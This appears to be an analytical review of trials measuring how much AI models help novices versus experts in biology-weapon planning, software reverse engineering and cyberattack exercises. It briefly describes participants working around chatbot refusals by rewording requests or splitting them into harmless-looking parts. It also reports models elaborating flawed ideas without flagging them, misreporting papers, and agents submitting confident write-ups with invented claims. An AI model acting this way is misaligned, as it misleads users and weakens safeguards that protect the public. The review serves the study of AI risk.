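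None of the gains was statistically significant by OpenAI's main test. OpenAI compared people with and without AI separately for each question, measure and group, then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, each would need a P value below 0.005. The correction reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. The footnote doesn't name the group, but it presumably refers to the biologists, whose gain was more than three times as large.

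OpenAI argues that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so a strict test may be wrong for this purpose. That is a reasonable argument for taking the biologists' gain seriously, but it doesn't apply to the comparison between the groups, which OpenAI did not test. By the usual formula, a trial with 25 people in each of the four sets can reliably detect a gain within one group if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, but a difference between the two groups' gains must be at least about 1.1.

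GPT-4 did not make either group faster, and people who had it did not rate the questions as easier. On almost every question, more people scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, although these differences weren't significant either. On two of the five questions, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as biologists without it. Like the similar result from Zhang and colleagues, this compares the groups' final performance, not how much each group improved with AI.

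### Whether the model version explains the gap

The biologists and the students used different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI gave the research version only to the biologists, whom it could supervise at a secure site. It noticed that people with the standard version spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards, which therefore partly explain why the students gained less.

Refusals probably don't account for the whole gap. If each refusal wiped out all the benefit of its conversation, refusals in 10% of conversations would have reduced the students' gain from about 0.28 points to 0.25, and 0.28 is still far below the biologists' 0.88. But the model was most likely to refuse the most relevant questions, and students who expected a refusal may not have asked at all. OpenAI's other count, which used GPT-4 to find refusals and technical errors, found 28 affected responses among students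 and 17 among biologists, a much smaller difference.

The research version also wrote differently from the standard version. In one example, it listed 18 items instead of 10 and gave more numbers. A longer list is more likely to contain the details a grader is looking for, so the biologists could have scored higher by copying what the model wrote. OpenAI similarly suspects that its completeness scores may partly measure how much people wrote.

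The scoring rule may also have widened the gap. Someone who missed a basic step got no credit for the more advanced steps that followed in that part of the answer. If students were more likely to miss the basics, they would have earned nothing for later steps that the model got right. The rule can understate what someone knows, but it is a fair measure of danger because a procedure with a broken first step doesn't work.

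About half the students used chatbots every day, while very few of the biologists did, which should have favoured the students. But OpenAI found no link between earlier chatbot use and accuracy, though its samples were small. The biologists asked more detailed questions, as the rival hypothesis predicts. That observation comes from reading ten responses from each group, and OpenAI doesn't show that the better questions led to better answers.

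OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, because its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25. The trial is some evidence that trained people can gain at least as much from an AI model as less trained people, but poor evidence that their training was the reason.

Much of the information in this trial was already online, and only the combination of GPT-4 and the internet was new. OpenAI found step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice easier to find than it had expected, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to be holding people back. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes OpenAI's trial and a similar one by RAND as tests of "sub-components of biological threats", such as planning or finding information. RAND's researchers had concluded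 that the models of the time did not improve access to information. OpenAI suggests that its own result may differ because its biologists had a model that didn't refuse requests, and because it tested more people, who worked alone and for less time.

### Anthropic's trials in 2025

Anthropic publishes its trials in system cards, the documents it releases with its models to describe how it tested them. Its early trials used less trained participants. In a small study the company described in March 2025, novices with AI wrote somewhat better plans than novices without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. In May 2025, the company reported a trial in which participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% on a planning task, about 2.5 times the 25% average of those with only the internet.

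Six months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a trial with biologists who had PhDs. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. This is smaller than the 2.5-fold gain, but the two trials used different models, tasks and marking schemes, so the difference doesn't show that less trained people gain more.

Because nobody can score more than 100%, a 1.97-fold increase means the PhD biologists in the control group must have averaged about 51% or less. They were highly trained, but the task was outside their field, since Anthropic recruited biologists without experience of biological weapons or defence against them. For this task, they were somewhere between novices and experts.

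### Eighteen ways to fail

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking abilities. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes the scoring in more detail. Participants had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a demanding virology task that scientists have already published. Graders marked it against a list worth 96 points. The list includes 18 critical items, and getting any of them wrong would make the whole procedure fail.

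The score out of 96 measures how much of the procedure is right, but someone could earn most of the marks and still have a useless procedure. Anthropic therefore based its warning level on the number of critical failures, which measures how far the procedure is from working. It would have considered the result notable if the group with AI had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
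|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than the control group, which had only six people. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an entry in an online AI wiki, gives the control group's average as 11.6 critical failures. This figure is approximate at best, since the same entry gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6, while Anthropic gives 6.6. If it is about right, biologists with Mythos Preview had over 60% fewer critical failures than those without AI. The control group would also have gotten almost two-thirds of the critical points wrong, which again suggests that they were not experts at this task.

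Yet nobody produced a procedure that would have worked. The best procedure had two critical failures, and all but two of the participants using Mythos Preview had at least four. An average of 4.3 failures on 18 critical points is a success rate of about 76%. If the points were equally hard and independent, someone with that rate would get all 18 right less than 1% of the time. At Anthropic's warning level of 1.8 failures, or 90% right, the chance would still be about 15%. These estimates are rough because real mistakes tend to cluster in some people's work, but they show why a large improvement in the average can leave the number of working procedures at zero.

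In the table, Opus 4.6 users made one more critical failure on average than Opus 4.5 users, even though Opus 4.6 is the newer model. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete their 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three. With about ten people in each group, chance could also be responsible. If the timetable or chance differences between recruits can move the average by a full failure, then the improvement of 1.3 failures from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview isn't clearly due to the better model.

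The last row, which matters most for the question of expertise, shows that Mythos Preview working alone with extra software tools did about as well as the biologists who were using it. Each of its five procedures scored at or above the biologists' median. A PhD in biology apparently added little, on average, to what the model could do alone. The best biologist had two critical failures and the model's best attempt had three, so some people may have improved on the model. But as a group, these biologists do not seem to have corrected more errors than they introduced. Relative to the model, they still did somewhat better than the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, who often scored below the models they were using.

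### Specialists judging the model

Anthropic also asks specialists to try to get dangerous help from its models and rate how much they received, a practice called red teaming. More than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, did this with Mythos Preview. They used a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. The highest rating was 3, given by two biology specialists.

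These ratings are opinions about usefulness, not measurements of uplift, and Palod and colleagues found that people can be wrong about whether AI helped them. Still, the ratings are consistent with specialists gaining speed and breadth but few new ideas. Specialists said the model could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session.

In a separate exercise, Anthropic gave ten biologists with PhDs but no weapons or defence background up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed, and even the best contained technical gaps. Specialists using the same model could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies abilities people already have, but the exercise supports only the narrower claim that the model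 did not lift these biologists to the level of specialists. How much either group gained is unknown, because Anthropic reports no comparison group without AI.

The graders also noticed that when a participant proposed an idea that couldn't work, the model sometimes elaborated on it without flagging the flaw. This is a particular problem for step-by-step explanations, because asking for more detail can make a bad idea look better.

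### When graders could not pick out the specialists

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports the most direct comparison so far between specialists and other trained biologists who all had AI. Anthropic ran the trial with Frontier Design Group. Five teams, each with one PhD biologist and someone who specialised in using AI models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

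The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and scored highest for innovation. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic conclude that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this task, and that specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed small technical problems. For example, the specialists spotted that several proposed defences would interfere with one another, which the model had not mentioned.

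No team worked without AI, so we can only guess how far behind the specialists the generalists would have been without it. They would probably have been far behind, in which case they must have gained more from AI than the specialists did, which would fit the classroom prediction. But seven of the nine participants who answered said the task would have been impossible without the model, which suggests that both kinds of biologist started from a low level.

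Five teams are also too few to show a difference. If expertise had no effect, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten by chance, so even that ranking would not have been statistically significant.

The submissions might look alike for other reasons. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it, so five teams that rely on it will submit similar work whatever they know. The AI specialists may have evened out the teams further. Including them helps separate knowledge of biology from skill with chatbots, but it means the result applies to generalists working with a skilled AI user, which most people don't have. The generalists were also microbiologists with doctorates, so the exercise provides little evidence about complete beginners.

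The red teaming of Mythos 5.1 points to a larger gap. Anthropic's in-house STEM Fellows tried the same kind of exercise as the outside specialists, with similar instructions. The specialists' scenarios were largely feasible, but the fellows' plans were only marginally feasible because their laboratory procedures and practical arrangements were incomplete. The fellows said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. However, the specialists rated their own scenarios, which probably raised their ratings.

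Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results only modestly different from those for Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses.

The newest results, from November 2026, are for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from its system card. Teams again had 16 hours, this time on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. The best report came from a team with expertise in those viruses. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other.

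Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies a seven- or eightfold speedup. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems mostly to help people produce impressive but unworkable plans much sooner. Such a plan could still be valuable to an expert who can find and fix its flaws.

### Two observations about who benefits

Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently reported that the model "helps most where the user knows least". This is what the classroom research predicts, and the specialists could compare their own field with others they knew less well. One of them warned that the impression might arise partly because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field, which would make the answers there seem more helpful.

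One finding from Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1 seems to point the other way. People who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. The model gave optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles, then readily revised the plans when someone objected. Some errors were tenfold or larger, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. It almost never invented references, but it sometimes misreported a real paper's findings, which only a reader familiar with the field is likely to notice.

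Both observations can be true of the same model. Suppose the model gets 14 of a procedure's 18 critical steps right, the average for Mythos Preview working alone. A beginner follows everything it recommends, while a specialist notices and fixes half of the wrong steps. The other figures in this example are invented.

| | Beginner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a given step right without AI | 10% | 60% |
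| Gets a given step right with AI | 78% | 89% |
| Gain per step | 68 points | 29 points |
| Gets all 18 steps right with AI | About 1% | About 12% |

The beginner gains more than twice as much as the specialist on each step, and would be right to say that the model helped enormously. But the specialist's chance of producing a working procedure rises from about one in 10,000 to about one in eight, while the beginner's rises from practically zero to one in 90. A trial would therefore correctly find that AI helps beginners most if it counted correct steps, but specialists most if it counted working procedures.

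The specialist's advantage depends entirely on how many errors they repair. If they repaired a quarter of them instead of half, their chance of a working procedure would fall to about 4%. Nobody has measured what share of errors specialists repair. The biologists using Mythos Preview did no better on average than the model alone, which suggests that the share can be close to zero even for people with doctorates if the task is outside their field. General scientific training may not be enough, and far fewer people may be able to repair the model's mistakes than the word "experts" implies.

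### Companies testing their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic designed these trials, chose what to measure and decided what to publish. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to find that it isn't dangerous, but it may also want its product to look powerful, so any bias could go either way. Both companies used outside specialists as graders, and OpenAI's graders did not know who had used AI. But the tasks and marking schemes are secret, for good reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the trials or check how a procedure was marked.

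Only three chemistry specialists rated Mythos 5.1. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, and the third gave it a 0. With so few ratings, replacing one person could change the conclusion, and the range suggests that the result depends a lot on what someone asks and how.

The models in the trials also differ from the ones most people can use. The biologists using Mythos Preview had a version with its safeguards removed, and much of the testing of Mythos 5.1 used a similar version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable, the generally available model, has strong biology safeguards. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to it. The trials therefore estimate what someone could do if the safeguards failed. Removing safeguards can also have side effects. Anthropic suspects that some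 of Mythos 5.1's poor judgement was worse in the version it tested than in the one it released.

Progress from one model to the next is hard to track because the exercises keep changing. The published results for Mythos 5.1 don't include a repeat of the virology trial, and Anthropic's later team exercises used different tasks and had no control group. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that its assessments increasingly rely on subjective judgement because the models now do so well on many automatically scored tests.

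Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these system cards, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 probably cannot replace the rarest experts, but he criticizes its method. Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, and he wants to know what higher number would have changed its conclusion. The virology trial did have a number to compare with the result, 1.8 critical failures. Mowshowitz also doubts that these exercises would show in advance when someone will work out how to overcome the models' weaknesses.

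## Novices and experts analysing unfamiliar software: the reverse-engineering experiment

In OpenAI's trial, students and biologists used different versions of GPT-4, which made their gains hard to compare. A cybersecurity experiment avoided that problem by giving novices and experts the same AI tools. In February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues reported in *Decompiling the Synergy* that AI roughly doubled the rate at which novices came to understand an unfamiliar program but made little difference to experts. At face value, this is what we would expect from the classroom research.

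### Reading a program without its source code

Programmers write source code in a language people can read, with comments and meaningful names such as "attempts_left". A compiler translates this into instructions for a processor and discards the comments and most of the names. Reverse engineering means figuring out what a compiled program does without its source code. Analysts usually start with a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs something resembling the source code. It can't recover the lost names, so the analyst sees variables called v4 and v5 and has to infer what they hold.

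Defenders reverse engineer malicious software to find out what it does, and closed-source programs to find flaws. Attackers can use the same skills to find flaws to exploit. EURECOM, a French research institute where some of the team work, also mentions "cracking", or getting around licence checks and copy protection.

### One program with AI and one without

Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 people who do reverse engineering about how they use AI. They then added features for the six uses they found to a standard decompiler. With a click, participants in the experiment could ask a model to summarise a function (a self-contained block of code), recognise a known algorithm, rename a function, rename its variables, look for security flaws or explain a standard library function. They could also chat freely with the model. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the alternatives were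 also from 2024 or earlier.

The experiment had 48 participants, 24 of whom called themselves experts and 24 novices. Each analysed two programs of about 450 lines, a server and an encrypted file manager, and explained in writing how to retrieve a piece of protected text from each. They had AI for one program, chosen at random, but not the other. They could read the code but not run it.

The novices reported an average of two years' experience in reverse engineering, compared with six for the experts. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts and looked for people who had already used AI for this work. Someone who had never used a decompiler might gain less than these novices, because they wouldn't know which function to ask about, or more, because they would have more to learn.

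Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. Seven points were for specific facts about the program, such as which standard algorithms it used, and the eighth was for a fully correct solution. The scorers agreed on 98% of the points, though Basque and colleagues don't mention blinding them to who had used AI.

The main measure is the understanding rate, the score divided by the time taken in minutes. This rewards speed, but it can also reward giving up. A person who stops after 20 minutes with 2 points has a rate of 0.10, while one who works for 100 minutes and gets 7 points has a rate of 0.07. Participants decided when to stop, and received the same $50 gift card whether or not their solutions were right.

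### What AI did to the novices' rate

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 8, both conditions combined | 3.12 | 4.79 |
| Points per minute without AI | 0.04 | Not stated |
| Points per minute with AI | 0.07 | Not stated |
| Change with AI | +98.55% (p = 0.03) | Small gain, not significant |
| Requests to the model | 789 | 728 |

The rates of 0.04 and 0.07 are rounded, which is why they give an increase of 75% rather than 98.55%. The unrounded rates must be close to 0.037 and 0.073 to give the larger figure. At those rates, a typical novice would earn about 2 points in an hour without AI and a little over 4 with it.

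Basque and colleagues also give 0.06 as the novices' rate without AI, in a passage that checks whether the experts were more skilled. That figure probably combines both conditions, because the average scores in the same passage, 3.12 and 4.79, match the averages over all the write-ups, and the midpoint of 0.037 and 0.073 is about 0.055, close to 0.06. If so, the experts' rate of 0.08 in that passage is also a combined figure.

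The rate combines score and time, so its doubling could mean that novices understood more, finished sooner or both. The published averages don't separate these possibilities. This matters for judging danger because a partial understanding, however quickly reached, may be useless to someone who needs the whole solution.

The two programs may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers found no significant difference between them when people worked without AI. But across both conditions, novices and experts each scored more than a point higher on the server than on the file manager. If more novices happened to have AI for the server, some of their apparent gain from AI would be due to the server being easier. The researchers don't report how many novices had AI for each program.

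### Did the novices gain more, and did they catch up?

The paper reports a significant gain for novices and a non-significant one for experts, but this doesn't show that novices gained more, because it reports no test of the difference between the two gains. The published effect size for novices implies that a randomly chosen novice result with AI would have a higher rate than one without it about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Even if the experts' figure had been exactly 50%, the difference between the groups would have a P value of roughly 0.1.

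This estimate, like the paper's own tests, treats the results with and without AI as if they came from different people. Comparing each person's results with and without AI might give a clearer answer. For now, the experiment is moderate evidence that novices gained more, but even a modest undetected gain among the experts would weaken that evidence.

The evidence that novices caught up with experts is weaker. Novices with AI did not differ significantly from experts, whether or not the experts had AI. But as in OpenAI's trial, the groups were too small to reliably detect anything but a large difference.

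Another result suggests that many novices did not catch up. Basque and colleagues ranked all 48 people by points per minute on the program for which they had AI. The top ten were five novices and five experts, who averaged 0.17, but the bottom ten were nine novices and one expert, who averaged 0.02. If expertise made no difference among people with AI, the chance of nine or more novices in the bottom ten would be only about 0.5%. AI seems to have let some novices work as fast as the best experts while others remained far slower, a gap that can't be seen from an average of 0.07.

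### Where the model's knowledge helped

The model was best at recognising things that other people had already described. In one example from Basque and colleagues' conference slides, a function contains several lines of arithmetic on variables with meaningless names. The model's one-sentence summary names the published encryption algorithm that the function carries out. An expert may recognise the pattern from experience, but a novice who doesn't know it would have to work through the arithmetic and might still not know what it was for.

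On the 13 functions that implemented well-known algorithms, the model chose an accurate name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. On the other 37 functions, the model was right 57% of the time and people were right 65% of the time, a difference that was not significant. This supports the prediction that AI helps novices most with knowledge that someone has written down.

Experts got some of the same help, but it didn't raise their overall rate. With AI, they got through four functions that used standard algorithms more than twice as fast, but spent several times as long on two custom functions, including one that handled requests to the server. Basque and colleagues think experts moved the time they saved to the harder parts of the program. Alternatively, the model's answers about those parts may have confused them. Either way, AI didn't lower the experts' overall rate, which a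 full expertise reversal effect would have done.

The experiment's design may have limited how much the AI helped experts. Only 75 of the 1,517 requests, about 5%, went through the free-form chat. For the rest, participants clicked a button that sent a prompt the researchers had written, so a novice and an expert asking about the same function sent the same question. Experts could rarely benefit from asking better questions, though they could still choose better which functions to ask about.

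Experience with AI made no measurable difference either. People who often used AI for reverse engineering asked it fewer questions, an average of 20 compared with 35 for the others, but they did no better with it. Most of the questions were ready-made, so this result is weak evidence about whether skill at writing prompts helps.

### Summaries, names and the order of work

Participants requested summaries 625 times, more than any other feature. A summary tells the user what a block of code does, which is closer to a bare result than to a step-by-step explanation. The experiment didn't compare summaries with longer explanations, so it can't show how much detail novices or experts needed.

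With AI, the average number of names, comments and other labels in the code rose from 41 to 67 for novices and from 54 to 84 for experts. The labels the model added had no detectable link with understanding (p = 0.34), but people who added more labels themselves tended to understand more (p = 0.01). The best results were associated with reading the model's summary or accepting its new variable names, then renaming the function oneself.

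Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function makes people commit to an idea of what it does. This is much like the self-explanation that helps students learn from worked examples. The evidence is only correlational, though, and people who already understand a function will find it easier to name.

*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-generated names more directly in a separate experiment. Forty students and professionals answered questions about four short pieces of code. For each piece, each person was randomly assigned to see either the decompiler's ordinary output or a version with names and types suggested by a specialised AI tool. The suggestions made no detectable difference to accuracy or speed, although people preferred the AI's names. This is evidence that such labels add little by themselves, and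 it is better evidence than the correlation because of the random assignment.

Basque and colleagues also found that people who asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it averaged 0.13 points per minute, compared with 0.08 for all AI users. Nine of the ten best performers worked this way. The ten best asked 1.7 questions per function, compared with 3.4 for the ten worst. These results are consistent with the prediction that AI helps most at the start of a task, but they could also arise because people who are stuck return to a function and ask again. Nobody has tested whether telling novices to ask early would help them.

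Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025), in *REx86*, found a similar split between local and overall understanding. They trained a small model to add comments to low-level code and tested it in a case study with 43 people. The comments significantly improved understanding of individual lines. The share of people who solved the whole task also rose, from 31% to 53%, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance in a study this small (p = 0.189).

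### Who followed the wrong leads

Twenty of the 96 write-ups in the main experiment described something that was wrong or didn't exist. Ten came from people with AI and ten from people without it, so AI did not increase the number of write-ups with mistakes. EURECOM says in its summary that AI suggestions sent people after false leads in about 20% of sessions, but that figure seems to be the share of all write-ups that contained a mistake, whether or not the writer had AI.

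AI did introduce a different kind of mistake. Three people reported a security flaw that the model had hallucinated. They spent more than twice as long as average on the functions involved, and according to the slides by Basque and colleagues, all three then stopped early with a wrong solution.

People asked the model to look for flaws only 34 times, and three of those requests, nearly one in eleven, led someone badly astray. The slides describe this as three hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%, which makes the problem look smaller than it was. The count includes only false leads that reached a write-up. At least one expert noticed an invented flaw and ignored it, so the model must have been wrong more often.

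Expertise didn't reliably protect people from the model's mistakes. EURECOM says experts often followed the model when it confidently suggested a flaw that wasn't there, and were among those most affected. The paper gives no breakdown by skill, and three cases would be too few for a useful comparison. People who used the flaw-finding feature more had lower scores, but they may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

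Yang and colleagues give a clearer example of how people come to accept a wrong label. In one question, their tool had swapped the labels of two of a function's inputs. Almost everyone who saw the code without the labels answered correctly, but nearly half of those who saw the labels answered incorrectly. Those who saw the labels and still answered correctly had checked how the code used each input, and some noticed that the labels contradicted it. The others had mostly trusted the labels. Across the study, people who answered incorrectly tended to rate the tool's suggested types as more helpful.

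Participants' impressions were just as unreliable in the main experiment. Forty-four of the 48 agreed that AI had helped them understand functions faster. Experts praised several features, although their measured rate had barely changed.

### What newer models change

The models in the experiment are now about two years old, and both the novices' gain and the experts' lack of one could be different today. In *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), from the German security company G DATA, a company analyst with 11 years in the field describes spending half an hour on the first stage of a malicious program before a much less experienced person used AI to produce a script that unpacked all of it.

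The analyst then tried newer models on a program that had once taken six hours to analyse by hand. They produced a working script in 30 minutes, and the analyst would allow another hour to check and improve it, which would still be a large gain for an expert. This is one person's experience with a problem they had already solved, but it suggests that the experiment's null result for experts may be partly due to its weak models and limited tools. The analyst also found that the models' reports often contained mistakes in key places and that their verdicts on whether a program was malicious could not be trusted. A script is easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it works. Novices may therefore gain most safely on tasks where they can see for themselves that an answer is wrong.

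Some models can now do the experiment's tasks without a person. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up by an overlapping team, which gave the same two programs to nine models working as agents that operated the decompiler themselves. On the server, the three best models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) averaged 6.6 to 6.8 points out of 7, compared with 6.7 for the ten people with the highest understanding rates. On the file manager, the models averaged 6.0 to 6.2 and the ten best people averaged 5.5. The models took about 11 minutes on each program, while those people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager.

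At that speed, the models earned more than half a point per minute, at least seven times the rate of the novices with AI in the original experiment. A novice who passed on such a model's answer would have beaten nearly every expert. The programs' source code was public before the developers trained some of these models, so it may have been in their training data. Unlike much malicious software, the programs are also short and contain nothing meant to disguise how they work.

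The other six models did worse. In 12 of the models' 17 attempts that scored zero, the model had barely looked at the program but still produced a complete write-up, with invented claims about what the code did. A novice would find this hard to notice because, unlike an expert, they might not be able to check the write-up against the program.

Agents are already changing how experts work. In *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, published by Hex-Rays, which makes the decompiler used in these experiments, the original study's lead author describes a qualifying round for a major hacking competition in 2026. Nobody on the team had a decompiler open, because their agents were doing the analysis. The people suggested approaches, rejected attacks that didn't work and improved the agents' tools. It is still hard to measure how much expertise adds to this kind of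 supervision, and the original experiment can't be used to do so because its participants got AI help through buttons and a chat window. RAND's cyberattack exercises cover both chatbots and agents.

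## Cyberattack exercises with chatbots and then with agents: the RAND studies

UK AISI commissioned RAND to test how much chatbots help less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains for novices than for people with technical skills, but few of the gains were statistically significant. Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND reported that AI agents could complete all of the trial's exercises with almost no human help. Novices may therefore no longer need the skills the trial measured.

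### Three exercises and two levels of skill

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants attempted capture-the-flag exercises, in which people break into deliberately weakened practice systems to retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves they got in. The three exercises covered network operations, weaknesses in operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. Each exercise took participants through a whole attack in a series of questions. Participants had eight hours for the exercises.

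Only half the participants could use AI chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all among the best available when the trial began.

Aguirre and colleagues sorted people into novices and "technical participants". The technical group was fairly advanced, and some had a background in cybersecurity, but they were not experts in attacking systems. RAND chose this range because it wanted to study attackers less skilled than expert offensive researchers. The trial therefore compares beginners with people partway to expertise, and can't show how much AI helps experts.

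On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Among participants who finished, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder exercises, with or without AI.

These results all lean towards a larger gain for novices, but Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence as limited, and a rough calculation shows why. If the two skill groups were the same size and everyone attempted the easiest exercise, about 39 people were in each of the four sets. The novices' 18-point gain would then have a margin of error of about 20 points. The 13-point gap between the two groups' gains would have a margin of about 30 points, so the technical participants could easily have gained more than the novices. RAND would have needed roughly 1,600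 people, ten times as many as it had, to detect a gap of that size reliably.

The choice between percentage points and ratios matters less here than in many comparisons. Novices gained more in percentage points, and they also gained more as a ratio if, as seems almost certain, novices without AI finished less often than technical participants without AI. Ceiling and floor effects are a bigger worry. Almost everyone failed the harder exercises, so only the easiest could show much difference between the groups, and it may have been too easy for the technical participants.

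The speed figures have a different weakness. They cover only the people who finished, and random assignment doesn't make the finishers in the two groups alike. If AI helped some weaker novices finish when they would otherwise have failed, those novices were probably among the slowest and would have lowered the AI group's average speed. The true speed-up for a novice who could have finished without AI may therefore be more than 2.2 times, but with so few finishers it could also be much less.

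### Help with getting started

Because each exercise was a series of questions, RAND could see where in an attack AI made a difference. Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. They contrast this with an "execution" boost, which would help with every part of the task.

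Beginners have a lot to gain from AI help at the start. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes capture-the-flag competitions as difficult for novices because the tools are complex and it is hard to see how they fit together. Novices who can't work out which tool to open never reach the questions that test their reasoning.

To see how the two kinds of help would look in the data, suppose an exercise has five questions and people must answer each one before going on to the next. Without AI, 40% of novices pass the first question, and 80% of those who reach any later question pass it. In one version, AI doubles the chance of passing the first question and does nothing else. In the other, it raises the chance of passing every question by 15%.

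| Share of novices who get past | Without AI | AI helps only at the start | AI helps equally throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 40% | 80% | 46% |
| Question 2 | 32% | 64% | 42% |
| Question 3 | 26% | 51% | 39% |
| Question 4 | 20% | 41% | 36% |
| Question 5 | 16% | 33% | 33% |

Both versions double the share who finish. But the gain shrinks from 40 points on question 1 to about 16 by the end when AI helps only at the start, and grows from 6 points to about 17 when AI helps throughout. RAND's finding looks like the start-only version.

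That pattern is not conclusive. If later questions are so hard that almost nobody passes them, the gain there will be small whatever AI contributes. AI may also help weaker participants reach the later questions, where they fail more often, and their failures could hide a benefit to everyone else.

The motivation result also needs some caution because, as in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people who knew they had no AI may have tried less hard. A real attacker without AI would not have been hoping for it. Still, motivation is a plausible part of the effect, since someone who gets a first success is more likely to keep trying. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers, in addition to continuing to fix known weaknesses.

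The finding fits the prediction that gains are largest at the start of a task, but it doesn't show that explanations caused the gains. A novice who pasted a command without reading the explanation would also have contributed to the onboarding uplift.

### When the chatbot refused

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, in which they reworded their questions or tried another approach. That is roughly 16 of the approximately 78 people in the AI group.

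In this respect, RAND's trial was closer to ordinary use than Active Site's, where participants had models without the usual filters. RAND's results are therefore best read as the uplift from chatbots with working safeguards, which could be much smaller than the uplift from the underlying models. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that researchers studying cybercrime communities also found that chatbot safeguards were significantly reducing harm.

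The effect of refusals on the comparison between the groups is less clear. Technical participants may have known how to break a request into harmless-looking parts, in which case refusals held novices back more. Or they may have triggered more refusals by asking more specific questions about attacks, while novices asked basic questions that a model would answer for any student. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial had a similar problem, but its two groups used different versions of the model, whereas in RAND's trial a difference in refusals would come from what people asked.

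### The same exercises with an agent

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercises with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, including those that nearly all the participants had failed to solve in eight hours. Model usage for the whole set cost less than $20.

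The researchers used plain prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. Apart from prompting, they only supervised a little, mainly to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

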